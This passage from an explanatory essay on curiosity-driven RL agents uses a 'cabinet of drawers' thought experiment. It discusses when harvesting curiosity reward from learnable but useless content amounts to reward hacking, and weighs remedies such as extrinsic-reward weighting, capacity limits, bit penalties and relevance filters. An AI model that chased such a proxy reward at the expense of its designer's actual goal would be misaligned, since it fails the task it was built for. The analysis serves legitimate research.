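| Disagreement between the two predictors | 0.0625 |
| Information gain, in nats | 0.19 |

The agent can collect this reward at every step by opening a new drawer each time. An ideal information-seeking agent would do the same. This would be consistent with the theorem about such an agent, because the cabinet is part of the true environment that the agent is supposed to learn.

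Whether watching learnable content is reward hacking depends on the designer's objective, which isn't true of watching static. The agent is succeeding if the designer wanted a more accurate world model, but failing if the designer wanted it to find the exit. The remedies for noise test only whether something can be learned, not whether learning it is useful.

The cabinet is a thought experiment, but a telephone directory or a long list of serial numbers would have much the same effect on an agent that could read.

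One reply is to add extrinsic reward to the curiosity reward. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and takes 200 steps to reach, and the agent earns 0.139 per step from the cabinet. Ignoring discounting, it earns more by walking to the goal if β, the weight on curiosity, is below 1/(200 × 0.139), or about 0.036. Burda and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their Atari tests, which would be low enough. As with the television, though, lowering β helps only after the agent has found the goal. Amayuelas and colleagues list the balance between curiosity and task reward as an open problem for language-model agents, whose possible actions include anything they can write.

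Limiting the model's capacity is another option. A network too small to memorise the cabinet eventually stops improving, so learning progress falls to zero. Under plain prediction error, the same limit makes the cabinet act like a noisy television, because the errors never go away. The limit can also backfire under learning progress if the network overwrites what it learned about old drawers as it learns new ones. The agent can then cycle through a finite cabinet forever and be rewarded for relearning it, without trying to exploit the bonus.

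A related idea is to penalise the agent for each bit it stores. Memorising a drawer takes one bit and saves one bit each time the agent opens that drawer again, so it is worthwhile only for drawers the agent will open repeatedly. A general rule, such as how doors work, takes a few bits and saves many. The penalty would therefore favour rules over lists of facts, although the agent needs some arbitrary facts, such as the code to a locked door.

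The most direct response is to weight what the agent learns by its relevance to a goal. Inverse-dynamics features do this crudely, by favouring whatever helps identify the agent's actions. Amayuelas and colleagues mention SENSEI, a system that explores using a notion of what is interesting that its designers fix in advance. They think how to choose what an agent should predict is still an unsolved problem, especially when the agent has no assigned task.

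Relevance is hard to judge in advance. The infant who wants the sweets on the cupboard needs to know about chairs, but nothing about a chair suggests sweets until he has learned to climb. A relevance filter strict enough to remove the cabinet of drawers might also remove the chair, while a looser one would keep both. People add curiosity to an agent because they can't specify which discoveries will matter, but they would have to specify at least part of that to set a relevance weight.
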